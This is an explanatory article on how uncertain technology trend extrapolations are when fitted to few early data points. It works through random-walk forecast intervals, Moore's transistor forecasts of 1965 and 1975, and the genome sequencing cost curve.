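# How trustworthy are technology trend extrapolations fitted to very few early data points?

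## How the error of a trend line grows when it rests on a few points

To extrapolate a trend, forecasters fit a curve to past measurements and extend it to a future date. They apply this method to the price of solar panels, the cost of reading a genome and, more recently, the abilities of AI systems. The best-known example is Moore's law, the engineer Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. The method is attractive for a young technology because it works without a theory of why the technology improves, which nobody has yet. But a young technology has a short record, and a line fitted to a short record can be badly wrong even when the trend is real.

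Suppose a new device has been on sale for six years, at yearly prices of $100, $90, $95, $74, $58 and $61. These made-up prices fluctuate about as much as solar module prices have historically. A company wants to forecast the device's price in ten years and know how far off the forecast could be.

### Exponential change and doubling time

Many technologies improve by a roughly constant percentage each year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the costs of 53 of them, from transistors to beer, and wrote the pattern as

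p(t) = p(0) · e^(μt),

where p is the price and t the time in years. The logarithm of both sides gives log p(t) = log p(0) + μt, which is the equation of a straight line. This is why exponential change looks straight on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios: the step from $100 to $50 is as long as the step from $50 to $25.

The slope of that line is the drift, μ, which is the average yearly change in the logarithm of the price. A drift of −0.10 means the price falls about 9.5% a year. When a quantity grows by a constant percentage, its doubling time is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the drift. Moore's two-year doubling corresponds to a drift of 0.35, or growth of about 41% a year. For a falling price, dividing 0.693 by the size of the drift gives the halving time, which is just under seven years at a drift of −0.10.

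Six prices give five yearly changes, which in logarithms are −0.11, +0.05, −0.25, −0.24 and +0.05. Their average, the drift, is −0.10, and their standard deviation, the volatility K, is 0.15. Farmer and Lafond's estimates for solar modules, from 34 yearly prices, are the same to two decimals. The sample length, m, is the number of yearly changes, here 5. The lead time, τ, is the number of years from the last price to the date being forecast, here 10.

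### A fixed line or a random walk

Everything now depends on what one takes the jumps to be. The traditional choice is a fixed line with independent errors. The logarithm of the price has a true line that it never leaves for long, and each year's price lands a little above or below it:

log p(t) = a + μt + e(t).

Under this model, one year's deviation from the trend line doesn't carry over to later years. If the price is 16% above the line this year, next year's expected price is back on the line.

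An ordinary least-squares fit of such a line to the six prices gives a forecast of about $18 in ten years. The textbook formula gives a 95% prediction interval of about $8 to $44, a range that should contain the future price with 95% probability. By this calculation, the device will almost certainly be cheaper than it is today.

Farmer and Lafond use a random walk with drift instead. Each year's price starts from last year's price, moves by the drift, and receives a new shock n(t):

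log p(t) = log p(t−1) + μ + n(t).

Writing this out from the first year gives

log p(t) = log p(0) + μt + n(1) + n(2) + … + n(t).

This model differs from the fixed line only in that shocks accumulate, but the difference is large. If the price comes out 16% too high one year, every later expected price is 16% higher too, because there is no fixed line to return to. This seems to fit much technical change better, since a factory that has found a cheaper process still has it the following year. It fits a brief shortage of materials or a mistake in the price survey less well.

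When the drift and the size of the shocks are known exactly, the two models differ in how the forecast error grows with lead time. *The Stark Difference Between the Prediction Intervals of Deterministic Trend Models*, a university lecture note, derives the variance for each. Around a fixed line, the variance of the forecast error is the same at every lead time, because the only error is the one in the target year. For a random walk, the variance τ years ahead is τ times that of a single shock, because τ shocks have accumulated. The note adds that most economists think the fixed-line interval is too optimistic, since real outcomes fall outside it much more than 5% of the time.

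Forecasters have to estimate the drift, and Sampson (1991), in *The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals*, showed that this makes the forecast variance grow with the square of the lead time in both models. The choice of model still matters at long range, because Sampson's comparison gives each model data that suit it. Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, raised this objection and pointed out that a real series comes from one process, so a forecaster who picks the other model gets the error bars wrong. They generated artificial series of 100 points from a random walk and fitted a fixed line to each. The reported standard error on the slope averaged 0.043 percentage points a year, but the slopes actually scattered by 0.515 percentage points, about twelve times as much. In general the reported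 figure is too small by a factor of around the square root of the number of points. The opposite mistake, fitting a random walk to data that stay close to a fixed line, overstates the uncertainty by about as much.

Six data points are too few to show whether the fixed line or the random walk is the right model. Farmer and Lafond consider most of their series, often 15 or 20 points long, much too short for the standard statistical test. They prefer the random walk because it gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short lead times, but it does not always do better. When Clements and Hendry tried both models on British national income from 1870 to 1993, the fixed line's intervals were generally too narrow and the random walk's too wide, and the fixed line did better on forecasts 75 and 100 years ahead. For technology forecasts of ten or twenty years, the random walk is the safer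 assumption, partly because it errs toward overstating the uncertainty.

### Why only the first and last prices count

To estimate the drift of a random walk, one averages the yearly changes. But each intermediate price enters that average twice, once as the end of one change and once as the start of the next, and so it cancels. What remains is

estimated drift = (last log price − first log price) / m.

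The device's drift is the logarithm of 61/100, divided by 5. The four values in between ($90, $95, $74 and $58) don't affect the drift, though they do affect the estimate of the volatility. *The forecasters' toolbox*, a set of university course slides, describes the method as extrapolating a line drawn between the first and last observations.

Using only the first and last of the six prices isn't wasteful if the data are a random walk, because the last price contains all the shocks up to that point. Clements and Hendry's formulas show that a least-squares slope through all the points would have a variance about a fifth larger than the estimate from those two prices.

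The drawback is that the forecast is sensitive to the first and last prices. If the last price had been $67 instead of $61, or 10% higher, the ten-year forecast would have been a third higher, because a higher last price both raises the forecast's starting point and flattens the slope. A first price 10% higher would have lowered the forecast by about 17%. Whoever chooses where a short series begins can therefore influence the forecast.

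### The forecast error, step by step

Farmer and Lafond derive the error of such a forecast by assuming that the shocks are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation K.

The true logarithm of the price τ years from now will be today's value, plus τ times the true drift, plus the τ shocks still to come. The forecast is today's value plus τ times the *estimated* drift. Subtracting one from the other, today's value drops out:

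error = τ · (true drift − estimated drift) + (sum of τ future shocks).

So there are two ways to be wrong. One can misjudge the slope, and the future can bring surprises.

The first part of the error comes from future shocks. These are independent, so their variances add, and the sum of τ shocks has a variance of τK². This part would remain even with unlimited past data.

The estimated drift is an average of m past changes, each with variance K², so its own variance is K²/m. The forecast multiplies the mistake in the drift by τ, and multiplying a quantity by τ multiplies its variance by τ². That makes the contribution of the misjudged slope τ²K²/m. Past shocks cause this part and future shocks cause the other, so the two are independent and their variances add:

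variance of the error = K² · (τ + τ²/m).

The τ² term comes from error in the estimated slope. That error pushes the forecast off in the same direction every year, so its effect grows in proportion to the lead time. Future shocks partly cancel, since some are up and some are down, so their typical sum grows only with the square root of the lead time. The two parts of the variance are equal when the lead time equals the sample length, and at longer lead times most of the variance comes from the slope. With five changes and a ten-year lead, τ is 10 and τ²/m is 20, so two-thirds of the variance comes from having estimated the slope from only five changes.

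The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same five changes. If those years happened to be calm, the estimate will be too low and the interval too narrow. The standard remedy is to replace the normal distribution with Student's t distribution, a bell curve with fatter tails that describes a normally distributed error divided by an estimated standard deviation. Its shape depends on its "degrees of freedom", here m − 1, because estimating the drift uses up one of the m changes. A 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard deviations either way with the normal distribution, 2.09 with Student's t at 19 degrees of freedom, and 2.78 at four.

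Farmer and Lafond wanted to compare errors across technologies that differ greatly in volatility, so they divided each error by the estimated K. The expected square of this normalised error is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m).

The factor in front is 1.12 for m = 20 and 2 for m = 5. For m = 3 its denominator is zero and the expected square is infinite, which is why Farmer and Lafond go no lower than m = 4. The expected square is infinite because three changes will occasionally be almost identical by chance, which makes the estimated volatility close to zero, and dividing an ordinary error by that estimate gives an enormous number. It does not mean that the price itself could go anywhere. A trend can look extremely regular for three or four years by chance, and a forecaster is likely to be most confident when it does.

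### Ten years ahead from six prices

For the device, K is 0.15 and the lead time τ is 10 years. With m = 5, τ + τ²/m is 30, and its square root is 5.48. The 95% interval therefore extends 2.78 × 0.15 × 5.48 = 2.28 in either direction on the logarithmic scale, which is a factor of e^2.28, or about 9.8, in price.

The central forecast is $61 × e^(−1), or about $22. Dividing and multiplying that by 9.8 gives an interval of $2.30 to $220. A price at the low end would change the industry, while the high end is more than three times today's price. From the same six prices, the fixed line gave a range of $8 to $44.

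The factor falls quickly as the record lengthens, and then slowly. These are the results of the formula for the same volatility and lead time:

| Yearly prices | Sample length m | τ + τ²/m | Multiplier from Student's t | 95% interval: factor either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 43.3 | 4.30 | 70 |
| 5 | 4 | 35 | 3.18 | 17 |
| 6 | 5 | 30 | 2.78 | 9.8 |
| 11 | 10 | 20 | 2.26 | 4.6 |
| 21 | 20 | 15 | 2.09 | 3.4 |
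| Unlimited | Unlimited | 10 | 1.96 | 2.5 |

Increasing the number of past prices from four to six reduces the forecast error far more than increasing it from eleven to twenty-one. More past prices can't bring the error factor below 2.5, because they don't remove the uncertainty from future shocks.

Much of the width at the top of the table comes from not knowing the volatility. *The forecasters' toolbox* gives 1.96 as the multiplier for a 95% interval, whatever the length of the series. Using 1.96 on six prices would by itself shrink the factor from 9.8 to 5.0. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, notes that it is customary to put estimated values into formulas that treat the parameters as known, and that the effect may not be trivial for samples smaller than about 50.

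Measuring more often improves the estimate of the volatility but not of the drift. Sixty monthly changes over the same five years would give a good estimate of K and bring the factor to about 5.2. The estimated drift would still depend only on the first and last prices, so it would be exactly as uncertain as before.

Volatility K matters even more than length because it is in the exponent. Doubling K from 0.15 to 0.30 squares the factor, from 9.8 to about 96. In Farmer and Lafond's data, K ranges from 0.02 for American milk to 0.83 for DNA sequencing. With six prices and a ten-year lead, the factor would be 1.4 for milk and about 300,000 for DNA sequencing, which is too large for the forecast to be useful.

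### The error bar on a slope is not a prediction interval

Published trends often come with an error bar on the slope or doubling time, which readers easily mistake for the uncertainty of the forecast. Chatfield distinguishes a confidence interval, which is for a fixed but unknown quantity such as the true drift, from a prediction interval, which is for a future value.

For the device, the standard error of the drift is K divided by the square root of m, or 0.067, which gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.10 ± 0.19. Although the price fell from $100 to $61, the six prices are compatible with a trend that halves the price every 2.4 years and with one that doubles it every eight. Extending only this uncertainty over ten years gives a factor of 6.4, compared with 9.8 for the full prediction interval, because it leaves out future shocks. Using the slope's error alone becomes more misleading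 as the record lengthens, because the gap grows proportionally. At m = 20, the slope alone gives a factor of 2.0 and the prediction interval gives 3.4. With unlimited data, the slope's error falls to zero, but the ten-year forecast is still uncertain by a factor of 2.5.

Fitting a fixed line to the six prices by least squares gives a slope of −0.12 ± 0.07, with an error bar little more than a third as wide as the random walk's. A reader would call that trend statistically significant, although it is not significant under the random walk.

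### What the formula leaves out

A factor of 9.8 is already wide, and most of what the formula omits would make it wider.

Shocks may not be independent. Farmer and Lafond found that a cost that has risen more than expected in one year tends to do so again in the next. One possible reason is that many of the yearly figures are averages over the year, and averaging a random walk is enough to make neighbouring changes resemble each other. Correlated shocks cancel less, so errors grow faster. Using the correlation that best matched the observed forecast errors, their extended formula raises the 20-change factor from 3.4 to about 5.1. For five changes it gives about 19 instead of 9.8, though the extended formula is only a rough approximation for samples that short.

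The drift may also change permanently, which is called a structural break. The formula covers only uncertainty about one constant slope, and we can't tell how likely a break is from a price that has never had one. Clements and Hendry think breaks of this general kind are probably one of the main causes of forecast failure in economics. The fitted curve may also have the wrong shape. Growth that will follow an S-curve starts almost exponentially and levels off at a ceiling, so it can look like a straight line on a logarithmic scale for years.

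Prices per unit can also miss changes in quality. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is much the same in every decade, although making it cleaner and safer adds to its cost. The price of a television set, however, can stay the same while its quality improves enormously. Farmer and Lafond kept such series because dropping every doubtful one would have left them with little data. They expect better units to improve the forecasts, so this is one of the few corrections that would narrow the intervals.

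Chatfield found that prediction intervals are generally too narrow. Forecasters judge a model by how closely it fits the data they already have, but its errors on new data are typically larger because they may have picked the wrong model or the world may have changed since they fitted it.

### Checking a forecast against what followed

An out-of-sample test avoids judging a model by its own fit, because it compares the forecast with data that played no part in making it. The forecaster can wait ten years for that data or run the test on history. In a historical test, called a hindcast, the forecaster fits only the data available by some past date and compares the forecast with what followed. Farmer and Lafond checked their formula with thousands of hindcasts, mostly with m = 5, the same length of record as the six prices here. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*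 (2017) used the same error formula as a benchmark for forecasts based on cumulative production, and Lafond (2025), in *Forecasting technological progress*, reviews a decade of such models.

A forecaster can also supplement a short record with a prior, which is a belief about the trend formed before looking at its data, usually based on other technologies. If very few manufactured products have tripled in price over a decade while their makers were still learning to produce them, the upper end of the range from $2.30 to $220 deserves less weight than the six prices alone would give it.

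## Transistors: Gordon Moore's five points of 1965

In 1965 the integrated circuit, a single piece of silicon containing several electronic components, was only a few years old, and many engineers still preferred to wire separate transistors together. Gordon Moore ran the research laboratory at Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian chipmaker, when *Electronics* magazine asked him to predict the next ten years of his industry. In *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits*, Moore (1965) extended a line through five points and predicted a thousandfold increase in components per circuit. How successful the forecast was depends on details that most retellings omit.

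### What Moore plotted

Moore's article is about cost. Putting more components (transistors, resistors, diodes or capacitors) on a chip makes each one cheaper, because they share the cost of the silicon and its package. But a more complex chip is also more likely to contain a defect, and past a certain size the cost of discarded chips pushes the cost per component up again. The cost per component is therefore lowest at some number in between, which Moore estimated at 50 in 1965. His talk reviewing his own forecasts, *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (Moore, 1995), gives a figure of about ten for 1962.

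His graph shows that number rising over time on a base-2 logarithmic scale, so each step up is a doubling. Moore didn't name the chips, but Laws (2019), in *Madeleine Moment Connects Moore's Law Artifacts*, worked out which they probably were from a handwritten note of Moore's that a colleague had kept for fifty years. The component counts below are from EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices*, which followed up that work.

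| Year | Fairchild device | Components | Base-2 logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Single transistor | 1 | 0 |
| 1962 | Type G logic gate | 7 | 2.8 |
| 1963 | Probably the Type S half-shift register | 18 | 4.2 |
| 1964 | 945 flip-flop | 34 | 5.1 |
| 1965 | 958 decade counter | 58 | 5.9 |

The identification of the 1963 chip is a guess based on the height of its point on the graph. The colleague's 1967 photograph of the chips shows a different 1963 chip, with 33 components. The 1962 count is also a little uncertain, because Moore remembered the first integrated circuit on the graph as having ten components.

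The first four devices were products. MIT ordered 100 of the Type G gates in February 1962 to evaluate them for the Apollo guidance computer. The fifth device was still in development, Moore told Mollick (2006), a historian of Moore's law. He called it "the next one coming" at a public event transcribed by Microprocessor Report (2005). The highest point on the graph was therefore a short-term forecast, though it was made by the person in charge of the laboratory.

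There are no points for 1960 or 1961, so half of the six-year span depends on the single transistor at the start. Moore chose the first planar transistor because Fairchild made it with the process later used for practical integrated circuits. That is a sensible reason, but an earlier transistor would also have counted as one component, and starting with it would have made the line less steep. EEJournal names a different Fairchild transistor as the first point, the 2N697, which the company was already advertising in August 1958. A least-squares fit starting in 1958 would have forecast about 20,000 components for 1975, compared with 64,000 for a fit starting in 1959.

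### The forecast and the reasons for it

Moore wrote that the number of components per chip had doubled roughly every year, and he saw "no reason to believe" that this rate would "not remain nearly constant". Ten more years of doubling would give 65,000 components by 1975.

He also had physical arguments. Existing methods could place a transistor in a square two thousandths of an inch wide, which allows 250,000 components per square inch. A chip with 65,000 would need only about a quarter of a square inch, and the silicon wafers of the day were an inch or more across. He knew of no fundamental obstacle to making every chip on a wafer work, though it would take engineering effort that nobody yet had an incentive to make. Heat would not be a barrier either, because a flat chip has a cooling surface close to every component, and smaller circuits can run faster on the same power per unit of area.

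These arguments make it plausible that somebody could build such a chip, but they don't imply 1975 rather than 1970 or 1985. Moore based the date only on the line. His cost curves implied slower growth. He expected from them that the cheapest chip of 1970 would have about 1,000 components, while the line gives about 2,000. Growth from 50 components in 1965 to 1,000 in 1970 is a factor of 20, and the same growth over the next five years would have led to 20,000 in 1975.

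Moore did not regard the forecast as precise, and Magid (2015), in *Moore's law turns 50*, quotes him calling it "a wild extrapolation". Moore wanted to persuade readers that integrated circuits would make electronics cheap, and a severalfold error would hardly have mattered for that purpose.

### How many components did a chip have in 1975?

According to Intel's *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, a page on the company's history, a new memory chip of 1975 had 65,536 components, which would put Moore's forecast within one percent. The page doesn't name the chip, and 65,536 is exactly what 16 yearly doublings from one component in 1959 would produce. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, a conference talk comparing the forecast with the outcome, Moore (1975) said the doubling rule implied an increase of "about 65,000-fold". Somebody may later have mistaken the expected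 figure for a count.

For 1975, Moore plotted a 16,384-bit charge-coupled device (CCD), a memory that stores data as packets of electric charge and passes them along a row. Twenty years later he gave its size as 32,000 components, counting two per bit. That is half the forecast, or nine doublings over the decade instead of ten.

Intel (1975) listed a 16,384-bit CCD memory, the 2416, as a new product in its catalogue, and Moore recalled that it was already on the market when he gave the talk. The technology was still immature. Belt (1975) described what appears to be another maker's CCD of the same capacity, with samples due that autumn and limited production about six months later.

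Other chips of 1975 were much further from 65,000 components. Dynamic memory (DRAM), the main type of computer memory at the time, uses a transistor and a capacitor for each bit. The largest DRAMs commonly sold in 1975 held 4,096 bits, so their storage arrays had about 8,000 components. American companies introduced the first 16K DRAMs in 1976, as Mollick notes, and Intel (1976) had one in its catalogue that year. Published counts for Intel's 8080, a leading microprocessor of the time, range from 4,500 to 6,000 transistors.

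| Chip counted in 1975 | Components | Share of 65,000 | Doubling time since 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCD memory, two components per bit | 32,800 | 50% | 13 months |
| The same CCD memory, one per bit | 16,400 | 25% | 15 months |
| 4K dynamic memory | 8,200 | 13% | 17 months |
| 8080 microprocessor | About 5,000 | 8% | 19 months |

The doubling times start from the 58 components of 1965. Computer History Museum's *1965* credits Moore with a correct forecast, especially for memory arrays, and notes that microprocessors were less dense. The CCD is a fair choice for measuring the most complex chip one could buy. But Moore's 1965 forecast was for the number of components per chip that minimized the cost per component, while his 1975 graph showed the most complex chips. He had reasoned in 1965 that these two numbers would be close, because costs rise steeply beyond the minimum. If they were still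 close in 1975, the forecast was too high by a factor of two, which is very good for a predicted thousandfold increase. Ordinary memory chips and processors had at most an eighth of the predicted 65,000 components.

The evidence on the years in between is mixed. Laws identified two more Fairchild chips, with 125 components in 1966 and 264 in 1967, that fall almost exactly on the line. However, Fairchild picked them to illustrate the trend in a talk, and the second count is an estimate from a photograph. Moore's 1975 graph has no chips between 1965 and 1968. Mollick found Moore's explanation in a 1979 article, which was that few products of those years came close to the complexity he thought possible. Mollick concludes that these products would have fallen below the line, but could not find exact counts.

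Moore's forecast became famous because it came true, so we can't use it to judge how often such forecasts come true. In *Moore's Law at Forty*, Moore (2006) recalled a 1964 conference panel at which several other semiconductor executives made predictions that hardly anyone remembers, including one that looked about ten years ahead.

### An interval from five points

The standard way to calculate how uncertain Moore should have been is to fit a fixed line by least squares. For the five counts in the first table, this gives a slope of 1.00 doublings a year, give or take 0.12, and a forecast of 64,000 for 1975. The points typically miss the line by only 13%, but the 95% prediction interval runs from 21,000 to 197,000, a factor of 3.1 either way.

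This interval is far too narrow for a ten-year forecast about an industry that had barely begun. A random walk fitted to the six solar-like prices in the previous section gave a factor of 9.8 over the same lead time. Only the most favourable of the four counts for 1975 lies inside Moore's interval.

The interval is narrow because the five points happen to lie close to a line. Fitting a line to five points leaves only three degrees of freedom, so the true scatter could plausibly be from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate. Student's t allows for this on average over many samples, but the interval can still be too narrow when a particular sample is unusually straight.

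Plotting a different chip for 1963 would have barely changed the trend but greatly changed the apparent precision. The other 1963 chip, the one in the photograph, was a real Fairchild product of about the right date. If Moore had plotted its 33 components instead of 18, the slope would have stayed at 1.01 doublings a year and the forecast would have been 83,000 components, with an interval from 2,000 to 3.5 million, a factor of 42 either way.

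Moore also chose his points to show the frontier of what manufacturers could make at low cost, so chips well below it did not qualify. Choosing points this way is legitimate for drawing a frontier, but it removes some of the irregularity that the formula uses to estimate volatility.

The random walk does better here. With the three-year gap treated as three yearly steps, it gives a volatility of 0.18, a forecast of 50,000 and an interval from about 2,700 to 950,000, which contains all four counts for 1975. But the interval depends on a volatility estimated from only four changes, which is a reason to estimate volatility from other technologies instead.

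### The second forecast: doubling every two years

In 1975 Moore revised the forecast, this time giving a reason for the rate. He split the 65,000-fold increase that the rule implied since 1959 into its causes. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, which together make 640. He attributed the remaining factor of roughly 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", mostly using up wasted space between components. A charge-coupled device has almost no wasted space, so he thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four.

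He therefore expected growth to slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade, and chips to hold several million components within ten years.

Moore got the slope about right, but the slowdown began at once, not some five years later as he had forecast. He had expected the delay because he knew that Intel had a 64K CCD almost ready and was working on a 256K one. Neither reached the market, because radiation from the packaging material corrupted the stored charge, to which CCDs were especially sensitive. Starting from 32,800 components, five more yearly doublings followed by slower growth would have given about six million in 1985, while an immediate slowdown would have given one million. Moore's inside knowledge made this forecast worse, and he later admitted that he should have trusted his calculation.

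In 1995, Moore expected a 64-megabit DRAM with some 67 million transistors to go on sale that year or the next, which meant the count had doubled about every 22 months since 1975. Larger chips and narrower lines, the two causes he had expected to continue, had together doubled the count every 21 months before 1975. The original yearly doubling was a good guide for the first ten years, but extending it to 1995 would have given 34 billion transistors, about 500 times too many.

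Microprocessors have followed the two-year rule closely. *Moore's Law@50* (Laws, 2015) reports that they grew from about 5,000 transistors in 1975 to nearly five million in 1995 and more than one billion in 2010. *Moore's Law proposed*, from the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, also puts the doubling time at about 24 months over forty years. Extended to 2024, the rule gives about 120 billion transistors, and Nvidia's Blackwell AI processor from that year has 104 billion on each of its two pieces of silicon. Transistor counts kept growing after processor clock speeds had levelled off. DRAM fell behind the rule, with capacity doubling only about every three years between 1995 and 2023, when the largest chips announced held 32 gigabits.

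So the accuracy of the second forecast also seems to depend on the chip. Mollick goes further and describes Moore's law as a series of different laws, each replacing the last as the industry changed what it made and measured. He found that transistors per square millimetre doubled about every 26 months in DRAM sold between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s, and he points out that people called this pace "Moore's law" only after observing it. This is a fair criticism of the popular version, but it applies less to the 1975 talk, in which Moore announced a slower rate in advance and explained what would produce it.

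### Did the industry make the forecast come true?

Many people in the industry think Moore's law succeeded because companies planned to meet it. In a 1997 interview, Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*, Moore himself called it partly "a self-fulfilling prophecy" because firms knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive, so they put in the effort. The industry's trade association drew up road maps for meeting it. According to Laws, Craig Barrett, a former head of Intel, said in 2002 that everyone at the company regarded the law as a fundamental expectation.

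Mollick describes how this pressure worked in memory chips. American companies tried to use techniques meant for the following generation in their 64K DRAMs and ran late. Japanese companies upgraded their 16K designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. When a few American firms dominated the market, a shared delay would have only postponed the whole generation, but now that they had Japanese competitors, they lost the market because of it.

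That story begins in the late 1970s, too late to explain the first forecast. Carver Mead coined the name "Moore's law" only around 1975, and two 1977 articles by Robert Noyce, who had founded Intel with Moore, brought the idea to a wide audience. Moore told Mollick that he doubted anybody was planning a business around even the 1975 forecast. For a long time neither Moore nor Intel owned an original copy of the 1965 article, and in 2005 Intel offered $10,000 for one.

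Even for the later period, it is hard to separate the law's effect from that of ordinary competition. The first company to sell a new generation of memory could expand production and cut its costs before rivals arrived, so each had a reason to hurry regardless of Moore's law. A shared target probably helped suppliers and competitors know what to prepare for and when. It may also have made the trend steadier. If companies spend more whenever they fall behind schedule, they can make up for a bad year later, and the series stays closer to a fixed line than a random walk would. Most young technologies have no such schedule, so forecasters can't assume the same steadiness for them.

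A schedule of planned products does not guarantee that a trend will continue either. In 1975 Intel was preparing two more generations of CCD memory, which would have continued the yearly doubling for several more years, but radiation from the packaging ended that plan.

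## Genome sequencing: the cost curve and the data forecast for 2025

Sequencing DNA means reading the order of its bases, the four chemical units whose order stores genetic information. A human genome has about three billion bases. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) tracked the cost of reading that many from 2001 to 2022, and its graph compares this cost with Moore's law. Sequencing companies had no equivalent of the chip industry's road maps, and the cost followed a much less regular path. Extrapolating from the first six yearly costs would have given a forecast of about $197,000 per genome for October 2015, when the recorded cost was $1,245.

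### What the series counts as cost

NHGRI funded several large sequencing centres, which reported what they spent and how many bases they read. NHGRI explains on its data page that the figures cover the production costs of staff, chemicals, initial data processing, overheads and machines written off over three years. They exclude developing new technology and most of the analysis, such as assembling the fragments into a genome.

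The cost per genome is calculated rather than taken from the bill for an actual genome. Wetterstrand and LoTempio describe the method in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*. Machines read DNA in short, overlapping fragments, so they must read each base several times, and the average number of times is called coverage. NHGRI multiplied the cost of reading a million bases by 3,000 and then by the coverage it thought necessary. In September 2001 a million bases cost $5,292, and sixfold coverage brought the genome to $95 million. Until 2009 most of the DNA that the centres read was not human. Researchers spent about $30 million on the whole project to sequence a dog, whose genome is roughly as long as a person's. They published the result in 2005, and NHGRI's calculated cost for October of that year was $13.8 million.

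Manufacturers advertise lower prices, but these cannot extend the NHGRI series because they measure something else. *Next‐Generation Sequencing in Infectious‐Disease Diagnostics* (2025) reports about $200 per genome for Illumina's NovaSeq X at full capacity, and a claim by Ultima Genomics that its platform could reach $100. Such prices typically exclude sample preparation, data storage and interpretation. A clinical test that includes all three costs about $3,400, and that figure cannot extend the series either.

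### A forecast from six yearly costs

Farmer and Lafond took one cost per year from the series, for September in 2001 and 2002 and for October after that. The six costs through 2006 are $95.3, $61.4, $40.2, $18.5, $13.8 and $10.5 million. The drift, not adjusted for inflation, is −0.44, which means the cost fell 36% a year and halved every 19 months. The volatility is 0.20.

Most of that volatility comes from the year to October 2004, when the cost fell 54%. Some of the drop may be an accounting effect, because NHGRI narrowed its definition of cost at some point in the funding programme that began in 2004.

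The random walk with drift gives these forecasts from October 2006:

| Date | Forecast | 95% prediction interval | Recorded cost | Forecast divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | $6.7 million | $3.7 million to $12.4 million | $7.1 million | 0.94 |
| October 2008 | $4.3 million | $1.7 million to $11 million | $343,000 | 13 |
| October 2011 | $1.2 million | $199,000 to $6.7 million | $7,743 | 149 |
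| October 2015 | $197,000 | $12,100 to $3.2 million | $1,245 | 158 |
| May 2022 | $10,800 | $126 to $918,000 | $525 | 20 |

The last recorded cost is from DataHub's *The evolution of DNA sequencing costs*. The forecast was accurate for only one year, and by 2015 the actual cost was about a tenth of the forecast interval's lower bound.

Other fits to the same data would not have helped. A fixed line through the six costs gives $139,000 for 2015, with an interval from $43,000 to $445,000. NHGRI published more than one cost a year, and a line through all 17 up to October 2006 gives $152,000. Farmer and Lafond's extended formula, which allows for correlated shocks, lowers the bottom of the random walk's interval only to about $5,300.

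The 2022 cost falls inside its forecast interval, but this is weak evidence for the method. The interval had widened to a factor of 85 either way, and the cost had been falling more slowly than the forecast assumed, which brought it back closer to the forecast.

### The change of method in 2008

All costs up to October 2007 are for Sanger sequencing, which laboratories had used since the 1970s. By the 2000s, Sanger machines sorted DNA fragments by length in thin glass tubes, 96 at a time. Newer machines fixed a huge number of fragments to a surface, copied them all at once and recorded each base as it was added. In slides for a reporters' workshop, NHGRI (2010) calculated that one Sanger machine from 2003 would need 26 years to read a human genome at sixfold coverage. A new machine from 2009 could read a genome at thirtyfold coverage in less than a month.

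NHGRI's series switched to the new machines in January 2008, and the cost per genome fell by a factor of 21 between October 2007 and October 2008. Across the six earlier costs, the natural logarithm of the cost had changed by an average of −0.44 a year, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The 2008 change was −3.04, which is 13 standard deviations from that average and would essentially never happen under a normal distribution. The drop was a different kind of event from the yearly fluctuations behind that standard deviation.

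The size of the break depends on the unit. The cost of reading a million bases fell by a factor of 104 over the same twelve months, five times as much as the cost per genome. The new machines produced much shorter fragments, so NHGRI raised the assumed coverage from six to thirty. Wetterstrand and LoTempio explain that the costs since 2008 are also for a different product, resequencing, in which analysts compare the fragments with an existing human genome. For a species without such a reference, the machines might have to read each base more often.

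The break also looks more sudden in the series than it was in laboratories. According to *Trends in IT Innovation to Build a Next Generation Bioinformatics Solution*, the new generation of machines appeared around 2005. NHGRI often collected data on new machines before the centres used them for production, but it counted testing a new platform as development and left it out of the curve. A forecaster who fitted a line in late 2006 was therefore extrapolating the cost of a method whose replacement already existed.

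### The slower decline after 2011

From October 2007 to October 2011, the cost per genome fell by a factor of more than 900, halving about every five months. Physics Today reported in 2010 that the exponential growth of sequencing "shows no signs of abating". However, the cost fell only 26% over the three years from October 2011.

One more large drop came in 2015, when Illumina's HiSeq X Ten helped bring the cost from about $4,200 in April to less than $1,400 in July. Wetterstrand and LoTempio note that its chemistry was largely unchanged and that the gain came from running many instruments in parallel. From October 2015 to May 2022 the cost fell about 12% a year, and it first went below $1,000 in 2019. The "$1,000 genome" had been a well-known target for developers for years, but it was not a forecast from a fitted trend.

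A trend fitted to only the five yearly costs from October 2007 to October 2011, when costs fell fast, would have forecast a genome for about $8 in October 2015. That is 150 times too low, an error about as large as that of the forecast from the slower Sanger years, which was 158 times too high.

Why the decline slowed is less clear. Rob Carlson, who had been collecting data on sequencing since 2000, attributed the fast progress to competition between technologies as well as between companies. In *On DNA and Transistors*, he contrasted this with chipmaking, where firms planned several generations ahead. Illumina's machines soon dominated production at the NHGRI centres, which stopped reporting on two rival platforms at the start of 2013. Weaker competition may therefore have slowed the decline. But the easiest improvements to the new method may also have run out, and the two explanations can't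 be separated using the cost series. Carlson gave the slowdown little weight at first, though he acknowledged that the cost might be returning to a slower pace of decline after the new technologies had changed the market.

### Carlson's curves of 2003

Carlson had published one of the first trend lines for sequencing, well before the break. While at the Molecular Sciences Institute in Berkeley, he wanted to estimate how fast biotechnology was improving but found almost no data. In *DNA synthesis cost data* (Carlson, 2022), he recalls phoning people for rough estimates and searching journals for figures on instruments. A reviewer of his 2003 paper objected that he was "unaware of any data suggesting that sequencing is improving exponentially". The physicist Freeman Dyson was also sceptical, and Carlson admits that the data were thin.

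His measure was productivity, the number of bases that one person could read in a day. The table he later released has four values for sequencing from before 2003:

| Year | Bases per person per day |
|---|---|
| 1986 | 25,600 |
| 1994 | 62,400 |
| 1997 | 422,000 |
| 1999 | 576,000 |

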